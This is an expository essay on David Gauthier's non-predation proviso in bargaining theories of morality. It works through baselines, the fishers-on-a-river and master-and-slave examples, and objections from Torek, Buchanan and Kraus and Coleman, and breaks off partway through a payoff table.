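# The non-predation proviso in bargaining theories of morality

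## What a bargaining baseline is and why it decides who gets what

The non-predation proviso is a rule about where a bargain may start. The philosopher David Gauthier (1986) proposed it in *Morals by agreement*, as part of a theory on which morality is what self-interested people would agree to in a bargain. The rule excludes from the starting position whatever one party has gained by making another worse off. If someone steals a neighbour's harvest and then offers to negotiate, the harvest still counts as the neighbour's when the bargaining starts. Other theorists have proposed starting positions in which the thief keeps the harvest. The debate is about whether Gauthier's starting position is better justified than theirs, and whether the thief has any reason to accept it.

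The theory behind the rule is contractarianism, the view that moral rules are those that self-interested agents would agree to for mutual advantage. The agents need not care about one another. Because they can harm each other and can produce more together than apart, each has a reason to accept limits on his conduct if the others do too. On this view, a rule's authority comes from the benefit to each party, not from God's will or an ideal of human nature. Most contractarians treat the agreement as a hypothetical test of a rule, not a historical event. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* traces the view to Thomas Hobbes and distinguishes it from contractualism, the Kantian theory of John Rawls and Thomas Scanlon, in which the parties already want to justify their conduct to one another.

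*Bargaining Our Way Into Morality* (Gauthier 1979) gives a simple example of the gains from agreement. Several factories discharge their waste into the air. Each saves money by doing so whatever the others do, yet the smoke costs the factories more in total than clean disposal would. An agreement to stop could leave them all better off, but each would still do best to go on polluting while the rest comply. This is the problem of compliance, and it is why Gauthier thinks that keeping the agreement is a matter of morality and not just prudence. There is also a bargaining problem. A factory that suffers little from smoke, or for which clean disposal is expensive, would lose by a plain ban, so the others have to pay it something. Many different payments would leave everyone ahead, and the choice among them depends on what each factory had to begin with.

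### The arithmetic of an equal split

The baseline, or initial bargaining position, is what a theory credits each party with before it divides the gains of agreement. The cooperative surplus is what the parties can have together beyond the sum of their baselines. Let S be the total that two parties produce together, and d1 and d2 their baselines. The surplus is then S − d1 − d2 (S itself is the whole product, not the surplus). If they split the surplus equally, party 1 receives its baseline and half the surplus:

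d1 + (S − d1 − d2)/2 = (S + d1 − d2)/2

Party 2 receives (S + d2 − d1)/2.

Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, give an example of two hot-dog vendors in a beach town. There are 200 customers at the beach and 80 at the airport. The first vendor makes three dollars on each customer and the second makes one. Without an agreement, both go to the beach, share the customers and earn 300 and 100 dollars a day. If the first had the beach to itself and the second went to the airport, they would earn 600 and 80, or 680 in all. That is 280 dollars more than they earn without an agreement. Splitting this surplus equally adds 140 dollars to what each would earn without an agreement, so the vendors end with 440 and 240. To reach this split, the first vendor pays the second 160 dollars a day to stay at the airport.

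All of this assumes a baseline of 300 and 100 dollars, which is already a choice. The political scientist Russell Hardin (1988), in *Bargaining for Justice*, describes the surplus in Gauthier's theory as the excess over what people could have produced without interacting at all. By that measure the vendors have no surplus. Each would sell to the whole beach if alone in town, and their separate incomes of 600 and 200 dollars would total 800, more than the 680 they can earn together. So the baseline can even determine whether there is anything to bargain over.

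The formula also determines how much a party gains by changing a baseline. It adds d1, subtracts d2, and halves both. If S stays fixed, you therefore gain half a unit by adding one unit to your own baseline or by destroying one unit of the other party's. Taking one unit from the other party does both, so you gain a whole unit. If the first vendor could pilfer 50 dollars a day from the second for as long as they had no agreement, the baselines would be 350 and 50 and the shares 490 and 190. The agreement would shift the full 50 dollars a day to the first vendor, although nobody pilfers anything under it.

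How a change in the baseline affects party 1's share depends on whether S stays fixed. If party 1 actually destroys a unit that party 2 would have contributed to the joint total, S and d2 both fall, the two changes cancel, and party 2 bears the whole loss. Destruction therefore benefits party 1 only as a threat of what would happen if talks failed. If party 1 makes a new unit and brings it into the agreement, S and d1 both rise, so party 1 gains a whole unit rather than half. Taking a unit from party 2 leaves S unchanged, apart from whatever the taking uses up, so party 1 gains a full unit whether the taking has already happened or is only in prospect. A self-interested bargainer who can count what he has taken in his baseline will therefore value a stolen unit exactly as much as one he made.

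Replacing the equal split with another rule of division does not seem to avoid this result. As Kalai and Kalai point out, all the major bargaining solutions coincide once the parties can pay each other in money and value each dollar alike, and each solution gives both sides the same increase over the baseline. Gauthier's own rule, minimax relative concession, picks the outcome that minimizes the largest concession anyone makes, measured as a fraction of the most that person could concede. Party 1 could hope for at most S − d2, which leaves party 2 with no gain, and would accept no less than d1, so the most it could concede is S − d1 − d2. Party 2 could concede the same amount. A dollar conceded is therefore the same fraction for both, the larger fraction is smallest when each concedes half of that amount, and party 1 again ends with (S + d1 − d2)/2.

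When the parties cannot pay each other, different bargaining rules can give different answers, but a lopsided baseline still affects the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) describes a case the philosopher Richard Braithwaite devised in the 1950s, in which Luke and Matthew both want a limited resource. A breakdown is the worst outcome for Luke but not for Matthew, so Matthew can press harder. The entry compares three rules of division, including John Nash's and Gauthier's, and all three give Matthew more than Luke, though they divide the resource differently. The encyclopedia reports that by a 2013 article Gauthier had stopped describing the problem as a bargain. He still measured each person's gain from a minimum at which that person gets none of the benefits of cooperation, so someone still has to decide where that minimum lies.

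### Three places to start

The economist James Buchanan took as his baseline what he called the natural distribution. Without agreed rules, people divide their effort between making things, taking things from others and guarding what they have. At some point no one can do better by dividing their effort differently, and what each person then holds is the natural distribution. Agreement is attractive because it frees the effort that went into taking and guarding.

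Nash and the economist John Harsanyi used a threat point, a baseline at which each party carries out the threat that most improves its bargaining position. In Nash's 1953 version, the parties first choose what each would do if they failed to agree, and then divide the gains from that point. Under the formula, Party 1's share rises with d1 − d2, so it wants the threat that makes this difference largest, even if that threat lowers its own d1, as long as it lowers d2 more. Party 2 wants the difference to be as small as possible. Their interests in choosing threats are therefore directly opposed, even though both gain by agreeing.

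Gauthier rejected both. His baseline is what each party would have if nobody had engaged in predation, which means making oneself better off by making someone else worse off, as in theft, enslavement or extortion.

A made-up example illustrates the three baselines. A weaver and a potter would each make 30 working alone in peace, and 100 between them in a shared workshop. The weaver is good at raiding. If she raids and he stands guard, she ends up with 36 and he ends up with 16. Raiding and guarding use up the other 8 of the 60 they would have made in peace. She could also threaten to wreck his kiln every time he rebuilds it. Carrying out the threat would take time from her weaving and leave her with 28 and him with nothing, and he has no better threat to make in return.

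| Baseline | Weaver starts with | Potter starts with | Surplus | Weaver ends with | Potter ends with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free of predation | 30 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| Natural distribution | 36 | 16 | 48 | 60 | 40 |
| Threat point | 28 | 0 | 72 | 64 | 36 |

The workshop, the skills and the rule of division are the same in every row. The weaver ends up with the most when bargaining starts from the threat point, even though she starts there with less than she would have had in peace. The surplus is also largest there, but that doesn't show the baseline is fair, because a more destructive baseline increases what the parties can gain by agreeing.

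Whether these answers conflict depends on what the baseline is for. A theory of bargaining may try to predict what people will settle on, or to justify it. In *Social Contract II* (1988), the economist Ken Binmore defends Nash's solution against Gauthier and insists that its purpose is to predict. He grants that it has no merit as an ethical concept. It is meant to work out what individual optimizers would agree to under certain ideal conditions, and disliking the result is no more an objection than disliking the answer to a sum. Someone with that aim needs the baseline that the parties actually face, however objectionable it is.

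Identifying the baseline takes some care. In a wage dispute, the talks might stall, leaving the workers on strike, or they might end for good, leaving the workers to take the best jobs they can find elsewhere. Economists have traditionally used the outside jobs as the baseline. Binmore argues that the baseline should be the strike unless the parties can bind themselves in advance, and that the outside jobs only set the minimum that a deal must give the workers. He also doubts that Nash's threats belong in a social contract, because they too require some way to make the parties carry them out. Theorists who use bargaining theory to predict outcomes therefore also disagree about baselines, but their disagreement is about what would happen.

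Gauthier wants to justify the outcome of a bargain rather than predict it. He writes in his 1986 book, as quoted in Percy Lehning's *Right Constraints?*, that "fair procedures yield an impartial outcome only from an impartial initial position". Splitting the surplus equally between a robber and his victim is a fair procedure, but the outcome isn't impartial because the bargain starts from a robbery. Buchanan is harder to place. His natural distribution describes where people would stand without rules, which sounds like prediction, but he too is a contractarian and thinks agreement from that point is what gives rules their standing. Lehning says the two differ over rights, which the contract creates for Buchanan but which exist before the bargain, and form its starting point, for Gauthier. Theorists concerned with fairness also use the threat point. Kalai and Kalai describe a scheme by Howard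 Raiffa, also from 1953, in which an arbiter looking for an equitable settlement starts from hypothetical threats much as Nash's bargainers do.

### What Gauthier has to show

A baseline that is meant to justify the outcome of a bargain needs a justification of its own, which is awkward for a contractarian because moral rules are supposed to come out of the agreement. A theorist who excludes theft from the starting position because theft is wrong has assumed a moral rule before the bargaining begins, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that it is then unclear what the agreement contributes. With no restriction at all, however, the outcome may be what Rawls described as "to each according to his threat advantage", which few people would recognise as morality. To avoid being arbitrary, the predation-free baseline must follow from something other than a prior dislike of predation,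 and Binmore thought it did not. He could see why Gauthier wanted his criteria for the initial position, but found the arguments for them "ad hoc". He also objected to selecting an initial position at all, because he held that a properly specified theory should make it inevitable.

The other question is whether a self-interested agent would accept the predation-free baseline. The weaver gives up 10 if she moves to it from the natural distribution and 14 if she moves from the threat point, and a contractarian cannot tell her to do so out of kindness. In 1979 Gauthier had no other reason to offer her. He imagined a planet with two islands. The Purple People have a just and prosperous society, while the Green People have ruined their land and are close to collapse. The Purples discover the Greens and could wipe them out without serious risk of retaliation. One party among the Purples urges trade,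 with each people's existing situation as the baseline. Another, whom Gauthier calls the Hobbists, replies that the true baseline is what would happen without agreement. The Purples would then do best to eliminate the Greens and take what they have, so there would be no bargain to strike and no question of justice.

Gauthier was sure that the Hobbists were wrong, even if no Purple felt any sympathy for the Greens. But he admitted that to say so he needed a constraint on the baseline, like the proviso Robert Nozick had drawn from John Locke, who held that whoever takes land from the common stock must leave "enough, and as good" for others. At that time, he thought he could not derive this constraint from rational choice. In the 1986 book, however, he argued that rational people would accept the proviso as part of narrow compliance, the disposition to keep only agreements that are close to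 fair, judged from a baseline free of predation. If enough potters have that disposition, the weaver who insists on counting her raids in the baseline may find that nobody keeps a deal with her.

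## Two fishers on one river: what the proviso forbids

Two people fish for a living on the same river. The upstream fisher dumps waste that kills many of the fish in the downstream fisher's stretch. Gauthier uses this case in *Morals by Agreement* to explain what his proviso forbids, and he concludes that the upstream fisher does not violate it. Hubin and Lambeth (1988), in *Providing for Rights*, remark that this might shock Locke, from whom the rule derives. But Gauthier wanted a rule against taking advantage of people, and the upstream fisher harms his neighbour without gaining anything from her.

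### From Locke's proviso to Gauthier's

Locke wanted to explain how a person could come to own part of a world that everyone at first held in common. He assumed that each man owns his body and his labour. *Rationality as the Condition of Individual Rights* (Saar, 2021) sets out Locke's argument that a man comes to own an unowned thing if he mixes his labour with it, uses it rather than letting it spoil, and leaves "enough, and as good" for others. Locke illustrated the last condition with a river. A man who takes a long drink from it injures nobody, because the others still have a whole river of the same water.

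Good land is rarely that plentiful. If we take Locke's words strictly, no one may acquire anything scarce, since whoever encloses a field leaves less for the rest. Nozick therefore interpreted the condition by its purpose, writing in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that it "is meant to ensure that the situation of others is not worsened". A man may then enclose a scarce field as long as the people who can no longer use it are no worse off as a result, perhaps because private farming has made food cheaper. Eric Mack (1992), in *Gauthier on Rights and Economic Rent*, says Nozick meant to compare people's circumstances under private property with their situation in a state of nature without it. Nozick's proviso is still only a limit on acquiring and holding things.

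Gauthier extended the proviso to everything people do to one another, so that it covers enslaving a neighbour as well as fencing a field. He also weakened it by allowing a person to worsen another's situation when that is the only way to avoid worsening his own, because he did not think that rational people who take no interest in each other's interests could accept a stricter rule. As Saar points out, Gauthier used the proviso to derive rights, including the right to one's own body that Locke had assumed. Locke and Nozick had used it to limit property rights that they justified in some other way.

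### The absence test

Gauthier uses an absence test to define "better" and "worse" in the proviso. I worsen your situation if you end up worse off than you would have expected to be had I been absent. I better my own situation through interaction with you if I prefer what I get to what I would have had in your absence. The second baseline is your absence because it makes no sense to ask how well I would be doing in my own.

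Suppose that each fisher would catch ten fish a day if alone on the river, and the waste reduces the downstream fisher's catch to six. Without the upstream fisher, she would catch ten, so he has worsened her situation. If she were absent, he would still dump the same waste and catch ten fish. So he hasn't bettered his own situation through interaction with her, and his dumping doesn't violate the proviso.

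He saves himself the trouble of burying the waste, but he would have done so even if nobody had ever lived downstream. The saving therefore does not count as a gain under the absence test, which compares his position with one in which she does not exist, rather than one in which he is a more considerate neighbour.

Gauthier reasons in the same way about a Columbus who settles among the inhabitants of a new land and uses it alongside them. His arrival puts more pressure on the land and makes the inhabitants worse off. But if he supports himself entirely and gains nothing from their presence, he does not violate the proviso, since he would live at least as well if the land were empty.

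The test also separates worsening someone's situation from failing to better it. In *Jules and the Tortist*, a later paper on tort law, Gauthier contrasts my pushing you into a river with my finding you in it and leaving you there. You end up in the water both times, but without me you would have been dry in the first case and just as wet in the second, so only the push worsens your situation. He makes an exception for a lifeguard, whose existing duty to rescue you changes what you could expect.

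Written out in symbols, the test has two comparisons and a link between them. Let a be how well off A would be without B, and b how well off B would be without A. If A does x, he violates the proviso when

A's position after x > a, and B's position after x < b,

and A's gain comes through the interaction that causes B's loss. The link matters because Gauthier allows losses that are merely incidental to a benefit. If I farm a field that you would otherwise have farmed, you may lose by it, but my crop does not depend on your having lost anything. Whether this is the right test is disputed, and Hubin and Lambeth have counterexamples in which it seems to excuse a slave owner.

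### Two wordings that are not equivalent

On page 203 of his book, Gauthier's proviso bans "worsening the situation of others" unless doing so is "necessary to avoid worsening one's own position" (the necessity wording). On page 205, it "prohibits bettering one's situation through interaction that worsens the situation of another" (the gain wording). In the passage Lehning quotes, Gauthier moves from one to the other with the words "Or, we may conveniently say", as if they were equivalent.

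The necessity wording and the gain wording of the proviso differ in what they forbid. Suppose that burying the waste would take the upstream fisher an hour and leave him with nine fish a day, one fewer than he would have in his neighbour's absence. Dumping is then necessary to avoid worsening his own position, and both wordings permit it. Now suppose that burying the waste would take no extra work and lose him no fish, but he dumps it anyway. The necessity wording forbids this because the harm is unnecessary. The gain wording still permits it because he is no better off than he would be alone.

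The two wordings therefore differ on pointless harm. Hubin and Lambeth treat the gain wording as the clearer statement of Gauthier's view and the necessity wording as misleading, and Gauthier's later paper supports them. In it, he denies relying on a principle against worsening anyone's situation and writes that his principle forbids an agent from "adding to or creating gains by displacing costs".

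This leaves out much of what people ordinarily call wrong. Someone who poisons a stream out of carelessness, and gains nothing, does not take advantage of anyone. Someone who poisons it because he enjoys the sight of empty nets would gain by the harm, since Gauthier measures gains by what people prefer. But Gauthier states the proviso for people who are indifferent to one another, and so sets spite and envy aside.

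Nozick would have treated the river differently. Torek (1994), in *Liberties, Not Rights*, notes that Nozick separately prohibits aggression, and that under this prohibition polluters must compensate the people they harm. They must do so even if paying would leave them worse off than if their victims had never existed. So although Gauthier's proviso is broader than Nozick's version of Locke's, because it covers all interaction, it protects people from harm less than Nozick's theory as a whole does.

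### Harming another to avoid a loss

The necessity wording contains a large exception, because I may worsen your position if that is the only way to keep mine from getting worse. Torek reports two further instructions from page 206 of Gauthier's book. I must minimize your loss when I have to worsen your situation to protect mine, and I may minimize my own loss when some loss to me is unavoidable. The duty to limit your loss seems to belong with the necessity wording, since the gain wording does not forbid harm from which I gain nothing.

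Neither instruction takes account of the relative size of the two losses. Suppose the upstream fisher would still lose one fish a day by burying the waste, but dumping it would now kill all ten of the fish his neighbour would have caught. If he has no other way of getting rid of it, he may dump it under the proviso. Hubin and Lambeth object that the proviso allows people to do arbitrarily great harm to others to avoid a slight loss, and they think an adequate version would require some proportion between the two. The objection seems right if the proviso is meant as a complete account of how people should treat one another. It has less force if the proviso only sets the starting point for a bargain, though even then the ruined fisher would enter the bargain with nothing.

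The exception is narrower where the person in danger can afford to pay. In *Jules and the Tortist* Gauthier discusses *Vincent v. Lake Erie*, a 1910 Minnesota case. A shipowner kept his boat tied to a dock during a storm, though his right to moor there had run out, and the boat did $500 of damage to the dock. The court held that he had acted reasonably but still had to pay. Gauthier agrees on both points. Rational people would agree in advance to let someone impose a cost on an unwilling owner to escape a serious peril, as long as the person escaping bears that cost. This fits the necessity wording if we distinguish using the dock from leaving its owner worse off. The shipowner had to use the dock to save his boat, but he did not have to leave its owner worse off, because he could pay for the repairs and still come out ahead.

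### When the two fishers trade

The pollution does violate the proviso once the fishers trade with each other. As Torek explains Gauthier's argument on pages 211 to 214, pollution lowers the downstream fisher's catch and so raises her demand for fish caught upstream. Suppose she wants at least eight fish a day. She would buy none if she caught ten, but if pollution cuts her catch to six, she has to buy two from the polluter, and she pays for them in baskets. Even after the trade, she is worse off than she would be without him, since she would then have ten fish and keep her baskets. He is better off than he would be without her, since he gets baskets that nobody else would make for him, and he gets them because of a shortage he created.

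His gain is objectionable only because part of it comes from a cost he has imposed on her. If he had kept the river clean and she had chosen to trade some baskets for fish, each would have been better off than without the other, and there would have been nothing wrong with his gain. According to Torek, Gauthier requires people who intend to trade to compensate each other fully for all the costs their activities impose.

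That is stricter than the absence test applied to the relationship as a whole. Trade might be so valuable to the downstream fisher that even with a dirty river she is better off than she would have been alone. The upstream fisher would then not have worsened her situation overall, and he would owe her nothing for the dead fish. Since Gauthier requires compensation for every harm, he has to apply the test to each harm separately and cannot let the benefits of trade offset the pollution.

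The same thing happens if they cooperate instead of trading. Suppose they could build a fish trap together and catch thirty fish a day if the dumping stops. If both baselines are ten, the surplus is ten and an equal split gives them fifteen fish each. If the bargain instead starts from what they catch while the upstream fisher is dumping, ten for him and six for her, the surplus is fourteen, so he ends with seventeen and she ends with thirteen. The dumping did nothing for him when they had no dealings, but it now gains him two fish a day, even though the agreement ends it. Gauthier's baseline removes this advantage by crediting her with the ten fish she would have caught without the dumping.

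However, the upstream fisher may dump as he likes until the two fishers have some prospect of dealing with each other, because the proviso applies to people only to the extent that they expect to benefit from cooperating.

### From the proviso to rights

Gauthier derives rights by applying the proviso both to an action and to interference with it. If a person's action does not violate the proviso, he has a liberty, which means only that he may act. He has a right only if interfering with that action would violate the proviso, so that others must leave him alone.

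Gauthier starts with the body and its powers. Without other people, each of us could use our own strength and skill but nobody else's. The upstream fisher is therefore no better off rowing his own boat than he would be alone. If the downstream fisher forces him to row hers, she gains something she could not have had in his absence, and he loses the use of his arms. Because the proviso forbids her use of his powers but allows his own, he has an exclusive right to them. The argument assumes that anyone who uses another person's body interferes with its owner's use of it. Hubin and Lambeth question this assumption by imagining a doctor who drugs people and puts their bodies to work at night without their ever noticing.

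Gauthier then turns to what people make with their powers. Suppose I cultivate land to eat what grows there. I would do the same if you did not exist, so I do not better my situation through interaction with you. If you seize the crop, you profit from my work and leave me worse off than I would be in your absence. So far this resembles Locke's argument, but the right that follows is weaker. Gauthier calls it "a right in the effects of one's labour", and it does not include exclusive possession of those effects. You may take my crop without asking if you leave me no worse off than before.

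For this you owe me full compensation, which covers my effort and the use I meant to make of the crop, but not market compensation, which is the price I could get by refusing to sell for less. If the crop is worth ten to me and sixteen to you, you may take it and give me ten, though in a sale I could hold out for closer to sixteen. Mack compares this with what legal theorists call a liability rule, under which anyone may take a thing if they pay its objectively determined value. He points out that someone who takes a thing under such a rule, even deliberately, owes only its value and never commits a crime by taking it.

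The last step gives people exclusive rights to land. Gauthier imagines an island that several families use in common. Eve, the head of one family, wants part of it as her own. If she takes too much, the others will be worse off. But secure possession would let her plan ahead and farm intensively, so she could live well on a small holding. She offers to give up her claim to the rest. Suppose ten families share a hundred acres, or ten acres each. If Eve takes eight, she betters her situation without worsening that of the other nine families, who have ninety-two acres between them, slightly more than ten each, and can also trade with her.

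Gauthier considers two people who might interfere with Eve. Someone who tries to return her land to common use would destroy the benefits of secure farming and make most people worse off, while someone who tries to take it over would simply gain at her expense. He concludes that both violate the proviso and that Eve has a right to her land.

Gauthier uses a different comparison for land than for bodies. He earlier asked how each person would fare if the other were absent, and now asks how everyone would fare under common use. Lehning describes the underlying principle as a guarantee that each stage leaves every person with at least as much as she could expect from the one before. This guarantee allows inequality. Eve may become much richer than the others, and people bring to the bargain whatever their unequal talents have allowed them to acquire.

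### Torek's objection

Torek accepts the proviso for the sake of argument but denies that it supports these property rights. In his view, it leaves people with extensive liberties to use things and few rights against interference. His argument begins with the materials people use to make things. Suppose I farm the most fertile field on the island, and you would have farmed it if I had not been there. My use of it forces you onto poorer land. At harvest time you take enough of my crop to make up for what you lost. This worsens my situation, but it does not better yours in the sense that matters, because it only puts you back where you would have been in my absence. So you do not violate the proviso, and you owe me no compensation. If I farm so badly that my whole crop is worth no more than what you lost, you may take all of it.

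In Torek's most vivid version, I have grown corn, and you are allergic to it. You take my corn, burn it on your own field to enrich the soil, and plant wheat. You still gain nothing from my existence, since without me you would have farmed the better field and had no need to take and burn my corn.

The fishers face the same problem even if the river is clean. Suppose the downstream fisher would catch ten fish a day if alone. The upstream fisher puts a net across the river and takes twelve, so that only six reach her. She then takes fish out of his basket until she is as well off as she would have been with ten of her own. By the absence test, neither has taken advantage of the other. He was at liberty to catch the fish, and she was at liberty to take them back. He may also try to guard the basket, but he cannot complain that she has violated a right.

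Torek uses the same reasoning against Gauthier's treatment of Buchanan. In Buchanan's simplified model, a scarce good falls from the sky onto two people, and each can try to take what has fallen on the other. Gauthier counts the taking as predation and starts the bargain from what fell on each person. Torek replies that if I had been absent, a portion that bounces off my head would have hit the ground, where you would have found it, so taking it does not make you better off than you would be without me. Its falling on me gives me no special claim to it unless it was someone's deliberate gift.

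His objection to Eve's claim is different. When Gauthier asks whether Eve's "exclusive use" of land violates the proviso, the phrase could mean that others have a duty to keep off, or just that they do keep off. If it means a duty, Gauthier is asking whether a duty violates a moral principle, which only actions can do, and he is assuming the duty he set out to prove. If it means only that others do keep off, Eve's claim passes the first test, but her neighbours may interfere with her as long as they compensate her. Torek imagines a man called Proudhon who takes some of her produce and fully compensates her for her labour and her intended use. Eve is no worse off than she would be without him. Other people may be worse off if her farming suffers, but Proudhon gets no advantage from them, so he does not violate the proviso.

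Torek thinks Gauthier could not insist that Proudhon pay whatever price Eve demands, because the absence test is based on how she would fare without Proudhon. In his absence she might sell her crop to others, and the value of those sales is already part of her intended use. She would not have any extra she could get by refusing to sell to Proudhon if he were absent, so he does not worsen her situation by denying it to her.

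### How much of the derivation survives

This objection does not defeat the right to one's body and powers. The downstream fisher may take back fish that would have swum down to her, but she would not have had the use of the upstream fisher's arms if he had been absent. Nor does the objection defeat the right to what one makes where the materials are plentiful, as with Locke's drinker at the full river, because using them leaves no one worse off. Torek's argument applies where one person's use of a scarce thing displaces another's.

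Gauthier could reply even there by drawing on his own treatment of the polluted river, where people who intend to trade must compensate each other for the losses they cause. If the downstream fisher empties the basket and then sells her neighbour the fish he lacks, she gains by his loss, just as he gained earlier by poisoning her stretch. Torek sets this requirement aside when discussing Proudhon, arguing that someone who restores common use is not dealing in the marketplace. But prospective partners are dealing in the marketplace, and they are the people Gauthier needs a baseline for.

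But the same reply applies to the upstream fisher. His net also made his neighbour worse off, so he must compensate her for the fish that no longer reach her. He owes her about as much as Torek would have let her take. Requiring compensation is better than a scramble over the basket because it replaces the scramble with a debt, but it does not give him a right to his whole catch. He has a right only to what remains once she is as well off as she would have been without him.

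Mack worries that a concern with the terms of trade could undermine even the right to one's own powers. A strong and skilful islander will drive a harder bargain with a weak one because he controls his own labour. The absence test seems to answer this worry. If the weak islander gains anything from the trade, he is better off than he would be if the strong one were absent, so the strong one has not worsened his situation by being strong.

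Exclusive rights to land are harder to defend. Gauthier shows that a system of private holdings could benefit everyone, which would be a good reason to agree to one. He does not show that people have such rights before any agreement. Torek makes a similar point against Nozick: someone who benefits from private property may have in mind another system that would benefit others too and himself even more. The argument would better fit Lehning's suggestion that people should make two agreements, one about rights and another about the surplus. The first agreement would then create property in land, but it would need a baseline of its own, which is a problem for Gauthier.

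Torek concludes that there is a baseline, but one quite different from Gauthier's. He thinks people competing for natural resources might settle into an equilibrium in which each defends what he is using and seldom raids others, out of prudence rather than duty. This equilibrium is close to Buchanan's natural distribution, which Gauthier meant to exclude, but it covers only scarce materials, not other people's bodies. It also complicates the simplest case of predation, the theft of a neighbour's harvest. The whole harvest still counts as the neighbour's if the thief would never have farmed the field. But if the neighbour's farming kept the thief from using the field, part of the harvest may be no more than the thief would have had in the neighbour's absence, and the proviso does not require him to return that part.

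## Masters and slaves: why a deal struck after coercion may not be kept

By Gauthier's derivation, each person has an exclusive right to his own strength and skill, so a master who lives off a slave's work takes advantage of her. The master is in the wrong, but that gives him no reason to stop. In *Morals by Agreement*, Gauthier begins looking for such a reason with a parable. The masters in a slave society spend a good deal on guards and whips. They could instead offer to end the coercion if the slaves go on serving them voluntarily. Both sides would gain from this bargain, because the masters would save the cost of force and the slaves would no longer suffer it.

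Gauthier doubts that the slaves would keep a bargain to go on serving their masters in return for an end to coercion. They would accept it to escape the coercion, and once that ended they would gain nothing by serving. Gauthier directs this argument at Buchanan, who would start the bargaining from a natural distribution that includes the effects of coercion.

### Why Buchanan starts from the coercion

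Buchanan starts the bargain from what each person can take and hold once the fighting has settled down. He does this because he thinks we can learn only from this what each party has to trade, not because he approves of coercion. "We start from here, from where we are," he writes in the preface to *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), which Liberty Fund publishes online, and not from an idealized world whose people have had a different history. A customer can buy a melon at a roadside stand because he and the seller agree on who owns it. Where there are no rights yet, people have no such agreement to build on, but they do know what each of them can hold. Anyone who starts the bargain elsewhere must decide who ought to own what before the parties have agreed to anything, and Buchanan considers that decision just the theorist's private opinion.

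In Buchanan's account, the first agreement is a kind of disarmament, in which neither party has to think the other is entitled to the goods he holds. Since the parties may be very unequal in strength, Buchanan sees no reason to expect equal rights. He extends this reasoning to slavery, where the strong can seize nearly everything the weak produce, and the weak may agree to work for them in return for keeping a little more than bare subsistence. He counts this as a contract because both sides can put less effort into fighting. Gauthier's parable describes nearly the same bargain.

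Buchanan also considers the starting point Locke would prefer, in which each person keeps what he makes. It is simple and everyone can recognise it, so people might well settle on it if it left them all better off than the fighting did. But a successful predator would be worse off under it, and Buchanan gives it no special standing that would oblige the predator to accept it.

### The bargain in numbers

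Suppose that under coercion the master has 7, after paying the guards, and the slave has 1. If they lived apart and left each other alone, the master would have 4 and the slave 5. Working together without guards, they would produce 13. From the coerced baseline, the surplus is 5, and splitting it equally gives the master 9.5 and the slave 3.5. From the predation-free baseline, the surplus is 4, and splitting it equally gives the master 6 and the slave 7.

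Say they agree that the master gets 9.5 and the slave 3.5, and the master dismisses the guards. The slave can now leave and live on 5, so she would lose 1.5 by keeping her word. Morris (1988), in *The Relation between Self-Interest and Justice in Contractarian Ethics*, quotes a passage in which Gauthier explains why it would be irrational to be disposed to do this. An unproductive transfer, he writes, "brings no new goods into being and involves no exchange of existing goods". One person loses something without receiving a benefit, while the other gains without providing a service. When the guards were there, the slave at least got some relief from them by working.

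This argument assumes that the guards are gone for good. If the master can call them back, the slave will not keep her 5 for long. After she leaves he has only 4, and recapturing her would return him to 7, so he gains by doing so as long as he loses less than 3 in restoring the coercion. She can foresee this, and since 3.5 is better than 1, she stays and the deal holds. But she is only acquiescing. She accepts the terms because refusal would be worse, and she will leave as soon as recapturing her would no longer benefit him.

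Buchanan gives a numerical example with the same structure. An agreement raises A's payoff from 9 to 19 and B's from 2 to 7. B could get 11 by breaking the agreement while A kept it, but B may expect A to retaliate, which would put B back at 2. Buchanan could therefore say that the masters in the parable blundered by disarming completely, and that coercion belongs in the baseline for as long as the masters can resume it. Gauthier conceded something close to this about people with superior technology. Whether a threat to resume coercion is itself predation is also disputed. Buchanan admits that fear of retaliation restrains people less as the group grows.

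Even if the guards can never return, the parable does not take us all the way to Gauthier's split.

| Master gets | Slave gets | Does he gain over coercion (7)? | Does she gain over leaving (5)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.5 | 3.5 | Yes | No |
| 7.5 | 5.5 | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | 7 | No | Yes |

A deal must give the slave between 5 and 6 if the master is to prefer it to coercion and she is to keep it once she is free. The first deal fails because she would leave, and the last because he would rather keep the guards. The middle deal meets both conditions and involves no unproductive transfer, since she earns more than she would alone. If we treat her freedom to leave as Binmore treats a striker's outside job, as a minimum rather than a baseline, she gets just 5 and the master gets 8. If coercion brought the master only 5.5, he would prefer the 6 he gets under Gauthier's terms. But nothing in the parable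 ensures that coercion brings him so little, so Gauthier needs some other reason for the slave to hold out for about 7 and for the master to give it to her.

### Broad and narrow compliance

Gauthier looks for that reason in people's dispositions. Koons (1994), in *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice*, explains that the argument assumes people can change how they make decisions and others have a reasonably good chance of telling what sort of person they are dealing with. Someone disposed to keep agreements will then get more offers of cooperation than someone who breaks them whenever that benefits them. So far, this argument only supports being trustworthy, and a trustworthy person might still accept terrible terms.

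A broadly compliant person will keep any agreement that leaves her better off than no cooperation, while a narrowly compliant person insists on terms that are close to fair by Gauthier's baseline. If broad compliance were rational, other people could profit by refusing to cooperate unless they got most of the gains (Koons calls such people "the unjust"). The broad complier would have to take whatever they offered, since even a small share is better than nothing. But if everyone is narrowly compliant, a person who demands most of the gains finds no partners, so nobody has a reason to demand them. Gauthier concludes that narrow compliance is the rational disposition.

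If a slave will keep any deal worth more than 1 to her, the master gains from the guards even after he dismisses them. They bring him 7 while he employs them and 9.5 afterwards. She can remove the second gain, but not the first, by refusing any deal worth far less than 7 to her.

### Kraus and Coleman's objection

The philosophers Jody Kraus and Jules Coleman argued in 1987 that Gauthier's argument for narrow compliance is too hasty. According to Koons, their criticism is that it is almost never rational to become narrowly compliant, because one person's disposition hardly affects how others behave. In a society where most people are broadly compliant and the rest are unjust, a lone narrow complier loses every chance to deal with the unjust and does not noticeably reduce their number. If nearly everyone is narrowly compliant, any one of them could gain by becoming broadly compliant and dealing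 with the few unjust people who remain, while everyone else's refusals keep that number low. If enough people do this, the deterrent to injustice disappears. An individual benefits from remaining narrowly compliant only at a tipping point, where one more defection would bring a surge of injustice.

Koons works this out in a game where three people each choose to be unjust, narrow or broad. If all three cooperate fairly, each gets 5. The table shows a player's payoffs from the narrow and broad dispositions.

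| The other two players | Payoff if narrow | Payoff if broad |
|---|---|---|
| Both unjust | 0 | 1 |
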